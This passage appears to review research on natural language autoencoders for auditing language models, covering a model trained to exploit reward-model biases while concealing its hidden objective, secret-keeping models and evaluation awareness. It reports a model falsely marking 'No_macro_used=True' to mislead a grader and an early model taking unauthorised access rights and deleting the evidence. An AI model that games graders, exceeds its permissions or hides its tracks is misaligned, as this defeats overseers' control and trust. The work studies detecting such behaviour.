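Researchers first trained a language model on documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and hide why. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model uses what it learned about errors in reward models to exploit them, which takes more than noticing chocolate in a recipe.

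Bricken and colleagues had earlier built automated auditors that could use sparse autoencoder features. These auditors succeeded when the autoencoder had been trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed when those documents were left out of the autoencoder's training data. The features may therefore have helped mainly by letting the auditors search for incriminating documents. In an audit of a real model, nobody may know which documents matter, and such documents may not exist.

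Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, both without the documents. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use different combinations of tools. When the auditor had no access to the model's training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but the auditor's reports mentioned no feature for bias in reward models.

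In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description that linked this to known biases of reward models. The translator mainly helped the auditor connect odd behaviours to one cause, and didn't significantly increase the number it found. When the auditor could search all of the training data, it looked mainly at the later stages, and the translator still raised the auditor's success rate. The translator gave no benefit when the auditor could search only the early training documents, because a search for "reward model" found the Oxford study almost immediately.

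This success depended partly on knowing which layer to use. The researchers trained the translator at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for the hidden objective. When translators were trained at a later layer, their outputs mentioned specific biases but not the general concept. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it too had learned about the Oxford study. If an activation encoded only "a recipe with unnecessary chocolate", the verbaliser might have supplied the rest from memory. The auditor would still have found the right cause, but the description would have been wrong about what the activation encoded.

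The system card has a similar example. Opus 4.6 read a prompt formatted like those in a published experiment about a fictional company called Jones Foods. Neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned the company, but some of the verbaliser's descriptions of the model's activations did. An earlier version of the model had mentioned the company's instructions in its replies, so the association was somewhere in the model. But we can't tell from a description whether the association was in that activation or only in the verbaliser's weights.

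Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark avoid part of this problem in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* by describing the difference between two models' activations. They compared models trained to keep a secret word with earlier versions of those models, and recovered the word for most of the secret-keeping models. Training the translator on such differences improved its results on new differences. The comparison requires an earlier version of the model, so it can show only what later training changed.

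### Tests modelled on audit questions

The auditing game has one planted answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presents tests for several kinds of questions auditors ask, using the open model Qwen3-8B.

One test concerned information that a model has but can't report well. The researchers collected blog posts, old books and English essays, and removed any that gave away the author's age, the period or the writer's native language. They asked Qwen to identify these details, once from the text and once from descriptions of its own activations on that text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The larger model Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a translator would have less to reveal about a stronger model in this test.

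Another test was whether a description of an activation could reveal why the model had made a mistake. Qwen received 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the right option, then one with the square on a wrong option. In some cases, it gave the wrong answer only because of the square, and in others it gave the same wrong answer without the square. A judge had to distinguish these cases using a description of the activation at the last square. Performance improved early in training, then stopped improving despite further training and all the researchers' changes to the translator.

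A broader benchmark gave similar results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims that a particular change to a prompt will change how often a model does something. In one example, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" affected whether the model misstated the function's range. Bazzani and Mossing report that natural language autoencoders and several other methods for reading activations predicted such effects no better than the transcript alone. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. An auditor who wants to know why a model did something may therefore have to change the prompt and run the model again, as the researchers did with the champagne.

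In a third test, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions of the invented part sometimes used phrases such as "mock license records". When Qwen hadn't made anything up, only about 1% of descriptions indicated that it had. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare translators.

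They also found that better reconstruction doesn't always make a translator more useful. All the scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the translator got worse at identifying when a book was written and at naming the method Qwen had used to solve a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that scores on their own tests rose with reconstruction accuracy, so the choice of test affects the conclusion.

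Rewarding the translator for true claims reduced its errors, but using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. Using it only for a short period at the end worked better. The judge could reward only claims it could check against the text, so this training gives little direct assurance that claims about the model's motives are true.

### Internal readings in later system cards

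Later audits used descriptions to investigate actions that were already suspicious. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are small stored programs. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead the grader. Bazzani and Mossing summarise another case, in which an early version of the same model gained access rights it shouldn't have had and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

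In both cases, anyone with the transcript can verify what the model did. The false line and the deleted evidence also make the proposed motives plausible without a translator, so the descriptions add less than they would for an innocent-looking action. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader when neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned one. Those descriptions are much harder to check against the transcript.

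By late 2026, Anthropic was also using internal readings to calculate overall rates. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes an investigator with interpretability tools reviewing each audit transcript and a judge scoring the findings from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the readings link the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

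Such a score includes a claim about cause, but cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. That effect matters more than the exact percentage. If suspicion makes the model behave better, tests overstate how safe it is with real users, but if the model behaves the same either way, the 43% is much less worrying.

Auditors will probably depend more on internal readings as models write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more work into detecting misbehaviour that models don't put in writing and investigating real incidents. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

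### Whether the checks support the reading or the translator

The mistranslated training examples support one reading of one model, but they don't show how often the translator is right. To estimate that from case studies, a reader would need to know how many leads the auditors followed and how many were wrong. Three confirmed leads would suggest a reliable tool if the auditors had followed four, but not if they had followed 300. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose their cases to show what the descriptions look like, and they don't give these numbers.

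The auditing game's 12% to 15% success rate covers every run, but it measures the whole procedure, including the auditor's skill and the choice of layer. It doesn't show how often the auditors who failed confidently named a wrong cause.

The measurements of test awareness, by contrast, support using the translator to compare groups of transcripts on one subject, but they don't verify any single description. An auditor can't infer from them that a particular model suspected a test when it made a particular choice.

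Most of this evidence also comes from one company studying its own models. Anthropic trained the models, built the translators and chose which cases to publish. Claude models wrote the summaries used at the start of the translator's training, graded its descriptions and carried out the automated audits. These models might agree because they share an assumption about what suspicion or deception looks like. The researchers graded some descriptions and audit reports by hand, but this checks only whether the grader read the text correctly. Outside researchers can repeat experiments on open models, as the Danish group did, but they can't search Claude's training data for mistranslated prompts.

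Developers could make the evidence easier to judge by recording each lead before checking it and publishing the failures too. They should report a separate success rate for each kind of claim, because a translator that is usually right about a user's language could still be wrong about most motives.
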